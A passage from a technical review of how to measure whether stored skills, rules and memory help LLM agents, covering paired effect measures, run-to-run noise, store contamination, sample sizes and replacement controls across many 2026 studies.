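On the 80 tasks where the agent retrieved a skill, it did worse with the library than without it. Retrieval looks helpful if we compare only the runs with the library, because the agent passed 75% of the tasks where it retrieved a skill and 63.3% of those where it did not.

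Cho and Park define two paired measures to separate these effects. The overall skill-access effect (OAE) covers every task:

$$OAE = \frac{b_{all} - c_{all}}{n_{all}} = \frac{16 - 16}{200} = 0$$

The retrieval-invoked actual-use effect (RAE) covers only the tasks where the agent searched and received at least one skill:

$$RAE = \frac{b_{ret} - c_{ret}}{n_{ret}} = \frac{10 - 14}{80} = -5 \text{ points}$$

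The effect on the remaining tasks is $(6-2)/120$, or +3.3 points. The overall effect is the weighted average of the RAE and this effect, which is $0.4 \times (-5) + 0.6 \times 3.3 = 0$.

The naive comparison is misleading because the two groups of tasks were not equally hard. Without the library, the agent passed 80% of one group and 60% of the other, a 20-point gap that has nothing to do with skills. The naive figure is this gap plus the RAE minus the effect on the other tasks, or $20 - 5 - 3.3 = 11.7$ points. If the agent had instead searched mainly on hard tasks, the gap would be negative, and a useful library could look harmful.

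### Seventeen models with a searchable library

Cho and Park tested 17 models on short programming problems from two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and on mathematics problems from Math500. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were small or already dated when the study appeared in September 2026. The library held nine skills for programming or eight for mathematics, and each search added the full text of the three best matches to the model's input. In the baseline runs, the prompt did not include the search tool.

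Thirteen models retrieved skills often enough on the programming problems to compare the two measures. Each worked on three samples of 80 MBPP+ problems and on HumanEval+, which gives 52 comparisons. The naive comparison and the RAE had opposite signs in 17 of these. The naive comparison was the positive one in 10 cases and the RAE in the other 7. So the bias can make a library look better or worse than it is.

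Some of these reversals are slight. GLM4-32B, for instance, went from +1.8 to −1.4 points, and a single task could account for the second figure. Others are large. On one MBPP+ sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a naive advantage of 46.2 points but an RAE of −23.1, with 1 task rescued and 19 harmed. The agent had retrieved skills on 78 of the 80 tasks, so the naive figure compares those 78 with only the other two. The RAE, which is paired, is much more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval from −33.3 to −12.8.

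In two cases on Math500, most of the damage seems to come from offering the model a search tool, whatever the skills contained. Llama-3.3-70B had a naive advantage of 14.2 points, an RAE of −39.4 and an even lower overall effect of −42.1. By Cho and Park's decomposition, it must have lost about 44 points on the tasks where it retrieved nothing, so the RAE is weaker evidence against the skills than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B lost 65.8 points without retrieving a single skill.

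### What the retrieved text contributed

To test the effect of the retrieved content, Cho and Park changed what the search returned. They used MBPP+ with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which they describe as the models with the strongest reversals in programming. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| What the search returned | DeepSeek-V3.2: RAE | DeepSeek-V3.2: all tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: RAE | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: all tasks |
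|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | undefined | −10.0 | undefined | −15.4 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Unrelated skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Misleading skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

The RAE is undefined when the search returns nothing, because no task then counts as having retrieval, but the overall effect can still be measured. Both models lost at least 10 points when they had the tool but got no skill text, more than half of what they lost with the normal skills. The RAE therefore combines the effects of the tool, the act of searching and the returned text, and cannot isolate what the agent did with the text.

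The table gives little sign that the models gained anything from the skills' content. Unrelated skills hurt performance about as much as the normal ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 even did better with misleading text. These comparisons are rough because the normal runs covered three different samples of tasks, while the control runs repeated one. When Cho and Park restricted the comparison to shared tasks, Gemini did worse with the normal skills than with filler in all three repetitions, but only one difference was statistically clear. DeepSeek did slightly better with the normal skills in two repetitions and equally well in the third. The number of skills returned was probably not the main problem, because both models also had a negative RAE when the search returned one skill or five.

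Cho and Park then checked whether the models had visibly used the skills they retrieved. GPT-5.5 labelled each answer from the task, the search query, excerpts from the skills and the answer itself, without being told whether the answer was correct. Of the 85 harmed cases, 58 were labelled as showing no clear use of the skills and 10 as showing appropriate use. In most of the rest, the tested model had misapplied a skill or broken the required output format, sometimes by leaving traces of the tool in its answer.

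The annotator found no clear use of the skills in 9 of the 13 rescued cases, including all 5 from Gemini. The paired counts still include these 9 as successes due to the library. They could be due to chance, or the retrieved text might have influenced the model without leaving a trace in its answers.

The labels are rough. Nine people relabelled 50 of the harmed cases, with three people assigned to each. When at least two of the three agreed, their label matched GPT-5.5's only 52% of the time. Agreement rose to 84% when the question was just whether the model had engaged with the skill. Cho and Park therefore conclude only that appropriate use was rare among the harmed cases.

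They also caution that the RAE is not an unbiased estimate of the effect of retrieving skills, because the run with the library determines which tasks count as having retrieval. Suppose the skills do nothing, and the agent searches only when a run is already going badly. Runs with a search would then fail more often than the paired runs without the library, which include both good and bad starts, and the RAE would be negative even though the library is harmless. This bias is less of a concern for DeepSeek-V3.2, which retrieved skills on 97% of the MBPP+ tasks, than for models that searched only occasionally. A stricter design would give the agent the search tool in every run and decide at random, after it searches, whether to return the skills.

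### What task success cannot show

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of pass rates can miss a rule's effect. Suppose an agent completes 98 of 100 tasks without the migration rule. Adding the rule can then raise the number of passes by at most two, even though it raises the number of schema checks from 72 to 90. This ceiling effect also appears in Han and colleagues' data, where both runs passed every check in 1,313 of 3,920 pairs, so the skill had no room to improve the score. Very hard tasks can also hide the effect, because an agent may follow a skill correctly and still fail.

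Li and colleagues try to adjust for the ceiling by reporting a normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

$$g = \frac{p_{skills} - p_{none}}{1 - p_{none}}$$

But as they acknowledge, an agent that rises from 90% to 95% has the same normalized gain, 0.5, as one that rises from 10% to 55%. The choice of measure can also change which agent seems to benefit more. In version 1.1, MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8, both in OpenHands, but GPT-5.5's normalized gain was higher (32.6% against 20.5%) because it started from a much higher pass rate.

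Averages can also hide large changes that cancel out. In the invented example, the outcome changed on 32 of 200 tasks, but the overall effect was zero. Han and colleagues found 240 pairs in which the two scores differed by at least half of the checks, yet the average effect was 0.3 points. Some of these differences were probably due to chance, but the misplaced automation files show that at least some were not. When a skill changes the agent's actions without changing the result, the pass rate stays the same.

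The measured gain from a skill depends on what the agent does without it, which varies by model. One of Han and colleagues' skills covers Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs. GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary software in four of ten assignments without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three setups installed the software in nine or ten assignments without any skill, and the skill did not consistently help them. A gain can also shrink when a newer model does better without skills. On version 1.1 in OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of tasks without skills and gained 11.1 points from them, while its successor, Opus 4.8, passed 45.7% without skills and gained 8.4 points.

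A lower baseline does not guarantee a larger gain, because the model must also be able to carry out the advice. In Cheng and colleagues' tests in Codex, Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate rose only from 2.3% to 6.9%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 42.2% to 54.0%. If a rule's measured gain disappears after the engineer switches models, the new model may already act that way without the rule, or it may be ignoring the rule. The engineer can't tell which from the pass rates alone.

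## Noise, leakage and inactive components in ablation tests

An ablation test removes one part of a system, such as a stored rule, and measures what changes. The result can mislead if random variation between runs is large compared with the rule's effect, if the runs with and without the rule differ in some other way, or if the rule never reached the agent. Researchers have found all three faults in their own tests.

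### Why two identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time, usually choosing at random among likely tokens. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. In practice the output still varies because servers group requests differently, which leads to slightly different rounding errors. These can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

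*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. It searched different places in each run after that, and only the second run produced a working patch.

If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, two runs disagree when the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse:

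$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.18 when $p = 0.9$. So comparing a fairly reliable agent with itself will still produce "rescued" and "harmed" tasks, in roughly equal numbers.

### Comparing an agent with itself

A same-condition comparison repeats the test with nothing changed, to measure how much the results differ anyway. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that were allowed 15 experiments to diagnose and repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse. GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50% of 54 systems in its first run and 35% in its second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039), so if the researchers had deleted a rule between the runs, they could easily have concluded that the rule helped.

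On a stricter measure, which also required a correct explanation of the fault, the score fell from 43% to 22% (p = 0.003). The researchers ran six such repeats across three models, with two measures each, so one p-value near 0.04 is unsurprising. A value of 0.003 is harder to explain by chance, and the provider may have changed something between the runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own ablations, where some conditions ran at least a day apart on a model with no fixed version. Alternating the two conditions within the same period reduces the risk.

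GPT-6 Astra's fix rate rose by 15 points when its input included the whole conversation instead of just its own notes. Part of that rise may be noise, because the rate also rose by 9 points in one of two repeats where nothing was changed.

The amount of noise depends on the task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results on simple, one-step requests vary much less. For *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues sent 150 of these requests to three models ten times at temperature 0, and at most 2.7% ever changed between pass and fail.

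Slightly rewording a request without changing its meaning had a larger effect than rerunning it. The published figures imply that two wordings of a request gave different outcomes in 0.3% to 4.4% of cases. The paper's headline figure, that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, is too high because it compares the spread of single items with the spread of whole-run averages. Adding a stored rule also changes the wording of the input, so rerunning the same input may underestimate the noise in a test of that rule.

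*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer runs, with three for each baseline setting and only one for most modified settings. This assumes that the modification leaves the noise unchanged, but a skill might make an agent more consistent. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### How many pairs a test needs

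Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of task pairs:

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect to detect and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference within a pair. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

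Suppose 20% of pairs disagree and the rule raises the pass rate by 2 points. Then the rule's runs rescue 11% of tasks and harm 9%, and the variance is $0.20 - 0.02^2 = 0.1996$:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1996}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

The number is large because the test has to detect the difference between about 429 rescued tasks and 351 harmed ones, and chance alone typically moves that difference by about 28.

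Kotawala warns that some popular sample-size calculators assume unpaired data, and that a common way of adjusting their output for pairing halves the sample size. In one example, the adjustment gives 515 pairs when the test needs 1,028.

Most tests of individual skills are far smaller. Han and colleagues had only 40 pairs for each skill. If their runs had been scored only as pass or fail, and 20% of pairs had disagreed, 40 pairs could reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that effects that reach significance in a small test tend to be overestimates, because chance helped them reach the threshold. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and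 the lead on that task had disappeared.

Repeating each task several times reduces the noise within tasks, but not the real differences in the rule's effect between tasks. If all of the disagreement in the example is noise, five runs per condition cut the number of tasks from 3,900 to about 780, though the total number of runs stays the same. If half of the variance arises because the rule helps on some tasks and hurts on others, five runs reduce the variance only from 0.20 to $0.10 + 0.10/5 = 0.12$, and the test needs about 2,350 tasks. Even with unlimited repeats, it would need about 1,960. An engineer can ignore the differences between tasks only if the conclusions don't need to extend beyond a fixed set of tasks.

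Adding independent cases can therefore be cheaper than repeating tests on the same ones. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) analyses 27 separate attempts by agents to improve their own software, enough to detect an average gain as small as about 6.5 points. Evaluating every saved version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. Running 126 attempts would cost about $85,000 in total and could make a gain of about 3 points detectable.

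### A memory test in which nothing used the memory

More runs do not help if the component under test never works. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (Son, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a question-answering system, built on Qwen3.5 models, that stores its reasoning and retrieves it when a similar question arrives. Across eight datasets, with 100 questions per condition, memory raised the average score by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.046, so the test found no clear benefit. The researchers got this result only after correcting several faults in their earlier tests, most of which had made memory look useful.

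In those earlier tests, the system saved its reasoning but never read it back, so both groups in every memory ablation ran without memory. A switch for disabling memory was also in the wrong program and did nothing. Neither fault produced an error message, and the tables of results looked normal.

Son and colleagues now require evidence that the component ran. They recommend including a counter in each run's summary and checking that it is above zero. They also send one question with memory on and one with memory off, and confirm that retrieval happens only with memory on. Checking only the memory-off case would not be enough, because a store that nobody has set up also retrieves nothing.

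For the migration rule, an engineer could save the complete input of every run and search it for the rule's text. The text should appear in all 100 runs of the group that keeps the rule and in none of the runs without it.

### Answers left in the store

Many agents add to their store after each task, so if a researcher repeats a test without clearing the store, the agent can retrieve its own earlier answers. Son and colleagues found that all 100 questions in one run already had stored reasoning from previous runs. On one dataset, scores rose with every successive run in all six groups of repeats, which would have a probability of about 0.0006 if run order had no effect. Clearing the old reasoning lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

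They suggest searching the store with the test questions before each run and treating any close match as contamination. Jarmak adds that the memory-writing model must not see the correct answers, since it could store them directly or in paraphrase.

Contamination probably also made the results noisier. Before the researchers began clearing the store between runs, repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.09 to ±0.10. Every difference they had planned to report from the baseline systems was smaller than this. After they began clearing the store, the standard deviation fell to 0.007 or less.

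They had missed the wider range because they estimated uncertainty by resampling the questions within a single run. That method accounts for variation from the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs, and here it understated the uncertainty by half. Another of their conditions is therefore that researchers estimate noise from repeated runs.

### Differences besides the rule

A comparison can also mislead when the two groups differ in something nobody meant to test. In one multiple-choice test, Son and colleagues had corrected the code that reads the agent's chosen letter, but only for the group with memory. Memory appeared to raise the score by 0.370. When both groups used the same code, the gain was 0.010.

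A server outage nearly caused a subtler error. On one dataset, 17 questions failed in the run without memory and one failed in the run with it. Scoring failed questions as zero put the run with memory ahead by 0.071, while excluding them put it behind by 0.006. The researchers left this dataset out of their average because it overlapped with three others. Including it would have given an overall interval of 0.001 to 0.065, and the outage would have made memory appear to have a statistically significant benefit.

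Memory systems can differ in many parts. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed one part at a time in systems that answer questions about long chat histories, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. On 88 questions, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from the chats, scored 72.7%, while a simpler system that retrieves passages from the original text scored 61.4%. The simpler system's score rose to 73.9% when Wang changed only its embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar passages.

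For a question about the length of the user's commute, the first embedding model found a passage that mentioned an hour, while the second found the correct answer, 45 minutes. Replacing the first model with the second raised the simpler system's score on all 500 questions from 47.2% to 53.4%. Mem0's apparent 11-point advantage is therefore weak evidence about whether extracting facts is better than keeping the original text. The results on the 88 questions don't prove that the systems are equal either, since the 90% interval runs from Mem0 being 10.8 points behind to 8.4 points ahead.

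A memory system also has to decide what to keep before it knows what the next task will require. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) separated this decision, called retention, from retrieval, which is choosing what to show the agent later. Each test supplied ten facts and then asked for particular ones, and the system could show three facts per question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the system showed the right fact.

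| What the store keeps | Shows the three newest facts | Shows the three best matches |
|---|---|---|
| The last five facts | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| All ten facts | 31.3 | 100.0 |

An earlier version of the evaluation in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and attributed the 68.7-point difference to better matching. With the same five facts available, better matching adds only 15.5 points. Huang attributes the other 53.2 points to keeping everything, but that split depends on the order of the changes. Keeping everything adds nothing while the system shows only the newest facts, so most of the gain requires both changes.

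When the store kept five facts and showed the best matches, all 319 failures happened because it had already deleted the needed fact. Similarly, if a store has deleted the migration rule, a missed schema check is not evidence that the agent ignores rules.

### Testing only the tasks where the store can help

Any particular rule is irrelevant to most tasks. In six of Son and colleagues' datasets, the store could return something for only 24% of the questions. Suppose a rule is relevant to 24% of tasks and raises the pass rate on those by 8.3 points. The average over all tasks then rises by only 2 points, and detecting that takes about 3,900 pairs if outcomes differ in 20% of them. Testing only the relevant tasks would take about 220 pairs.

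Choosing those tasks is the difficult part. Keeping only the tasks where the agent retrieved something brings back the selection bias that Cho and Park described. Son and colleagues instead calculated which questions were similar enough to earlier ones for the store to return a match, which does not depend on how the agent behaved. But a match is not always useful. On two datasets, more than half disappeared when the researchers removed the instructions that every question shared.

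Among the 138 questions with a possible match, memory changed the score by −0.012 (interval −0.073 to 0.046). The interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Memory could not affect the other questions, so any clear difference on them would reveal a fault in the test. The difference there was 0.009, which was compatible with zero.

One task in Jarmak's comparison looked ideal for testing a search tool, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without using the tool. Jarmak dropped the task and advises researchers to fix such exclusion rules before they see any outcomes. Choosing tasks from pilot runs and measuring the effect in new runs is safer still. The report should also include results for the full set of tasks, because a rule can do harm when the system retrieves it for the wrong task, and a test on only relevant tasks would miss that.

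### What a report of an ablation should state

The recommendations of Jarmak and Son and colleagues suggest that a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact text that the researchers removed, and the prompts, settings and software versions that they held fixed, with the dates of the runs if the provider offers no fixed model version;
- how many runs in each group received the text;
- how the researchers cleared the store and checked it for answers to the test;
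- how they chose the tasks, when they set the exclusion rules, and the result on the full set;
- the order of the runs, and how many in each group failed or timed out;
- the number of runs per task, and how much the results varied when nothing changed;
- the effect with its uncertainty, and the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected.

In the migration example, the 95% interval for the 18-point effect is about 7 to 29 points if the runs are independent. If they came from only ten migrations, each run ten times, the report should include this, because the effect on other migrations would be less certain than that interval implies.

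## Whether the content matters or only the presence of text

Even a careful ablation may not show why a stored rule helped, because any extra text, even a heading for advice, can change how a model behaves. Replacement controls test whether the rule's content matters by swapping the rule for other text instead of deleting it.

### What deleting a rule changes

The migration rule might reach the model as a numbered item under the heading "Lessons from similar tasks". Deleting the item and its heading removes the instruction to run the schema check, but it also shortens the input and removes a block with a particular format. The model also loses the signal that somebody has advice about this kind of task, which might have made it more careful. Each text that could replace the item and its heading removes some of these features and keeps others.

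| Replacement | What the model receives | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | The heading with nothing under it | The signal that help exists | The rule's meaning and length |
| Filler | The heading and a line of meaningless symbols | The signal, the layout and perhaps the length | All of the rule's meaning |
| Unrelated rule | "If a change adds an image, compress it before the upload" | The signal, the format, the length and the tone of an instruction | Relevance to the task |
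| Shuffled steps | A record of an earlier migration with its steps in random order | The words and the length | The order of the steps |
| Corrupted rule | "If a change touches a database [ERROR], run the schema check before the tests" | Most of the words | Part of the meaning |

An engineer learns most by comparing neighbouring conditions. Comparing no rule with an empty slot shows the effect of the heading, and comparing an unrelated rule with the real one shows the effect of relevant content. Cho and Park used filler and unrelated skills as controls of this kind.

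None of these replacements is neutral, because a line of symbols is unusual in an input and an agent might follow an unrelated rule.

### Four memory systems with altered contents

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest set of replacement tests, with 13 models on nine benchmarks. They used four systems. ExpeL supplies both raw records and condensed rules, while ReasoningBank supplies only condensed lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet collects heuristics, partial solutions and code snippets from its own earlier answers. G-Memory serves a team of agents and holds condensed lessons, raw records that people curated in advance, and raw records that the agents collected as they worked.

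The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied or corrupted the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or symbols. In separate runs, they removed each kind of text completely. They call an agent faithful to its experience if altering the experience significantly changes its behaviour, but they mostly compare how many tasks it completes.

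Altering the raw records usually hurt the agents' performance a lot. With Qwen3-235B in G-Memory, agents completed 78.4% of 134 simulated household chores, but only 47.8% after the researchers replaced the curated records with unrelated ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

Altering the condensed lessons usually made little difference. When the researchers replaced G-Memory's lessons with symbols, the Qwen3-235B agents completed 77.6% of the chores, one chore fewer than with the original lessons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ExpeL, accuracy on 100 trivia questions was 53% with the original rules and between 47% and 56% with altered ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. Larger models were no more sensitive to these changes. Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, success rose with size, but all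 six depended much more on raw records than on rules.

Some of the damage from altered records may come from bad examples rather than missing information. In the paper's illustration of an irrelevant record, a question about someone's birthplace is followed by searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes". An agent that imitated this record could do worse than an agent with no record. But removing ExpeL's raw records also caused large losses on most tasks, so the agents must have got something useful from them.

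### When symbols worked as well as advice

ReasoningBank is the more revealing case because it stores lessons without raw records that could overshadow them. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate in all four groups of WebArena tasks (a shop, a site's administration pages, a forum and a map). But when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant statements or symbols, the success rate hardly fell and sometimes rose slightly. Altering the lessons also had small or inconsistent effects with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

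They conclude that the lessons improved performance but that the agent did not rely on their content. If so, some of the gain that Ouyang and colleagues reported for the same model and benchmark may have come from the mere presence of text.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The smallest group has 106 tasks, and if two conditions disagree on 20% of them, chance alone typically shifts the difference in success rate by about four percentage points. If removing the lessons had no effect, success would still fall in all four groups one time in 16. It is also hard to see how a line of symbols would help an agent use a website, unless the heading above it is what helps.

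### Three proposed causes

One of three explanations Zhao and colleagues offer for the weak effect of condensed lessons is that the lessons are often too vague or do not fit the task. To check this, they classified WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, between 62% and 79% of these failures, depending on the group, happened because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, half of the failures on map tasks came from jumping to conclusions.

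In one of these failures, a customer asked what refund to expect, including shipping. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was visible. It reported the visible total and failed, whereas without the lessons it opened the order, found the shipping fee and succeeded.

This example doesn't fit well with the claim that agents ignore condensed lessons, because the agent cited a lesson and acted on it. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, replacing them with symbols could leave average performance unchanged even though the agent had been using them.

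Another proposed cause lies in how the model processes its input. The researchers scored how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, using a method that they call integrated gradients:

$$IG_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{T} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ contains the weights of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, which determine how much each token draws on the others. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the output a low probability. The gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would change the loss, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A token scores highly if the model attends to it and that attention affects the loss. The score for a part of the prompt is an average over its tokens.

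In Qwen3 models running ExpeL, the condensed rules scored low in every layer, whether or not the researchers had altered them. Raw records scored moderately, and the agent's current trajectory dominated the later layers.

These scores are weaker evidence than the replacement tests. To save memory, the researchers approximated them from the gradients of the tokens' embeddings, and only for the prompt just before the agent's final action. Suppose the migration rule leads an agent to run the schema check at step 5, and the agent's final action, at step 20, is to report that it has finished. By then the result of the check is part of the current trajectory, so the rule could score low even though it caused the check. Averaging over tokens can also hide the influence of a long rule in which only a few words matter.

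The remaining explanation is that some tasks do not benefit from stored experience. Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62% and 48% on two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts. With altered rules, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 44% to 47% on the second. Altering the raw records made just as little difference, so these tests cannot show that agents neglect rules in particular.

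### What an unchanged score can mean

If an engineer corrupts the migration rule and the agent completes just as many tasks, the model may never have received the rule. This is unlikely in ExpeL or ReasoningBank, where the software inserts the text.

The model may also have received the rule and failed to act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured this with facts that had changed over time. In 55 test episodes, the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

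A third possibility is that the model worked out the original rule from the corrupted text. For example, "If a change touches a database [ERROR], run the schema check before the tests" is still a usable rule. Zhao and colleagues describe their corruption as distorting actions and reversing causal relations, but their printed example mostly replaces scattered words with error markers. The instruction to look up an exact name when search results conflict is still readable. If most of the corrupted rules were like this one, the test mainly shows that agents can understand rules with a few words missing.

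Plausible errors are harder to repair than obvious damage. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent whose text memory had a size limit, so it had to rewrite its memory to keep what mattered. Changing details in 40% of the conversation turns lowered recall from 76% to 60%. Random text in 40% of the turns had no consistent effect, even though it affected about as many turns containing answers. The model may have recognised the random text as noise, but it had no way to tell that a changed detail was wrong.

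Finally, corrupting the rule may have changed how often the agent ran the schema check, which a count of completed tasks can miss.

### Unrelated text of the same length

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Wei-Jung Huang, 2026) uses a more careful control than symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skills, covering data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting. Huang paired each with a skill about setting up office supplies that had the same layout and was within 1% of the same length. Huang chose coherent advice because random strings could be an unrealistic distraction, but cautions that even this control is not a harmless placebo.

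Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 56 tasks. They passed 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with an unrelated office-supply skill. The relevant skill's advantage over the unrelated one was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4.

So the content of these skills added little or nothing. The study does not show that models ignore skills in general, because these skills gave no benefit that their content could explain. Huang also did not test an expert-written skill, so it is unclear whether these tasks could have shown the benefit of a good one.

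*VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 coding tasks, each paired with a lesson from earlier work on the same project. The researchers kept a task only if its lesson raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then gave the same lessons to other models. As a control, three of these models received a passage of everyday sentences about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat.

| Model | No memory | Irrelevant passage | Lesson from the project |
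|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 69.1% | 74.3% |

The irrelevant passage lowered success by 0.7 to 3.4 points, so the presence of text does not explain the gains from the lessons. Success was 3 to 5 points higher with the lesson than with the passage on every model, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the lesson seemed to have no effect when compared with no memory. These differences are small for 111 tasks, and the intervals for every comparison with no memory include zero. The passage and the lessons also differed in length.

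The control is most informative about run length. GLM-5 needed 66.2 steps per task with the lessons, down from 77.1 without them, but it needed only 69.3 with the passage about dumplings. Most of the reduction therefore did not depend on relevant advice, so a shorter run is poor evidence that an agent used its memory.

Another test examined whether harmful records did harm because of their length or their content. Four existing memory systems had supplied these models with records from the same projects, and many of the harmful records contained instructions left over from old tasks. Deleting the lines with these instructions raised the average number of successful runs out of four by 0.60. Deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48. The researchers conclude that the records did harm mainly because they were long. Some of the recovery may be due to chance, since they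 had selected records whose first runs went badly.

### Cases in which the content mattered

Other experiments found large effects of content. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studied agents trained to save notes in files, because the harness clears the conversation when it becomes too long. At the first clearing, the researchers split each run into three copies that differed only in their notes. One kept its own notes, one had blank files, and one received notes of the same length from a different task in the same environment.

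Blank files lowered success by 14.1 points and the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5, so text of the right length and format preserved only 2.6 of the 14.1 points. This result probably differs so much from the WebArena one because the notes recorded the agent's progress on the current task, and the agent had no other record of it after the clearing. By contrast, a general lesson about using websites often repeats what the model already knows.

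Content also matters when two texts cover the same subject but give different advice. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one harmful. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 40.0% of attempts at 30 tasks with the useful skills, 20.0% with the harmful ones and 23.0% with none. The presence of a skill cannot explain the 20-point gap between the useful and harmful skills, because the agent had a skill in both cases. However, the researchers lacked the data to estimate the gap's uncertainty.

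Even without a placebo, the direction of a change can indicate whether the content mattered. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models short notes about a user and asked them about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the search results held fixed. When a note expressed a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. The presence of extra text alone might change which sources a model cites, but it would not favour the publisher named in the note.

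### Directives and descriptions

How a rule is worded may also affect whether the agent acts on it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, built a memory for users' corrections to agents, such as which revenue measure to use or whether to write "USD" next to an amount. In each of their 71 scenarios, the agent receives corrections during one piece of work, and they then test whether it applies them to a new case, such as a different company.

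Claude Opus 4.7 complied 10% of the time with no memory and 55% of the time when the system retrieved passages from past conversations. The final version of the system turns corrections into short commands marked "RULE" and delivers them when they become relevant. With this version, Claude Opus 4.7 complied 95% of the time, and five other models, including GPT-5.5, complied between 93% and 97% of the time.

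An intermediate version turned patterns in the agent's own tool errors into commands but left users' corrections as retrieved descriptions. The agent followed the commands reliably but often ignored the corrections. Adding a one-sentence reason to each command did not help and sometimes slightly reduced compliance. Vahdat and Vaezipoor think a reason leads the model to evaluate the rule and perhaps override it.

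These results show that agents can depend heavily on short, condensed rules, which limits the scope of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. They are weaker evidence that the imperative wording is responsible. In the intermediate version, the commands also appeared under a heading that called them mandatory. The final version changed the wording, timing and placement together, and used about 159 tokens of memory per query, compared with 1,705 for the retrieved passages. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that their design cannot separate these effects. They also built both the system and the benchmark.

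Wording also cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the ExpeL rules that Zhao and colleagues print are already instructions. A likelier reason is that the studies measured different things. Vahdat and Vaezipoor checked whether the agent's behavior matched the correction, which it rarely did without memory, while Zhao and colleagues checked whether their agent completed tasks that it could often complete without any rule.

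To isolate the wording, an engineer could write two versions of the migration rule with the same length and position. One would read "RULE: run the schema check before the tests if a change touches a migration". The other would be a note that a user once asked for the schema check to run before the tests on such a change.

### The same text on different tasks

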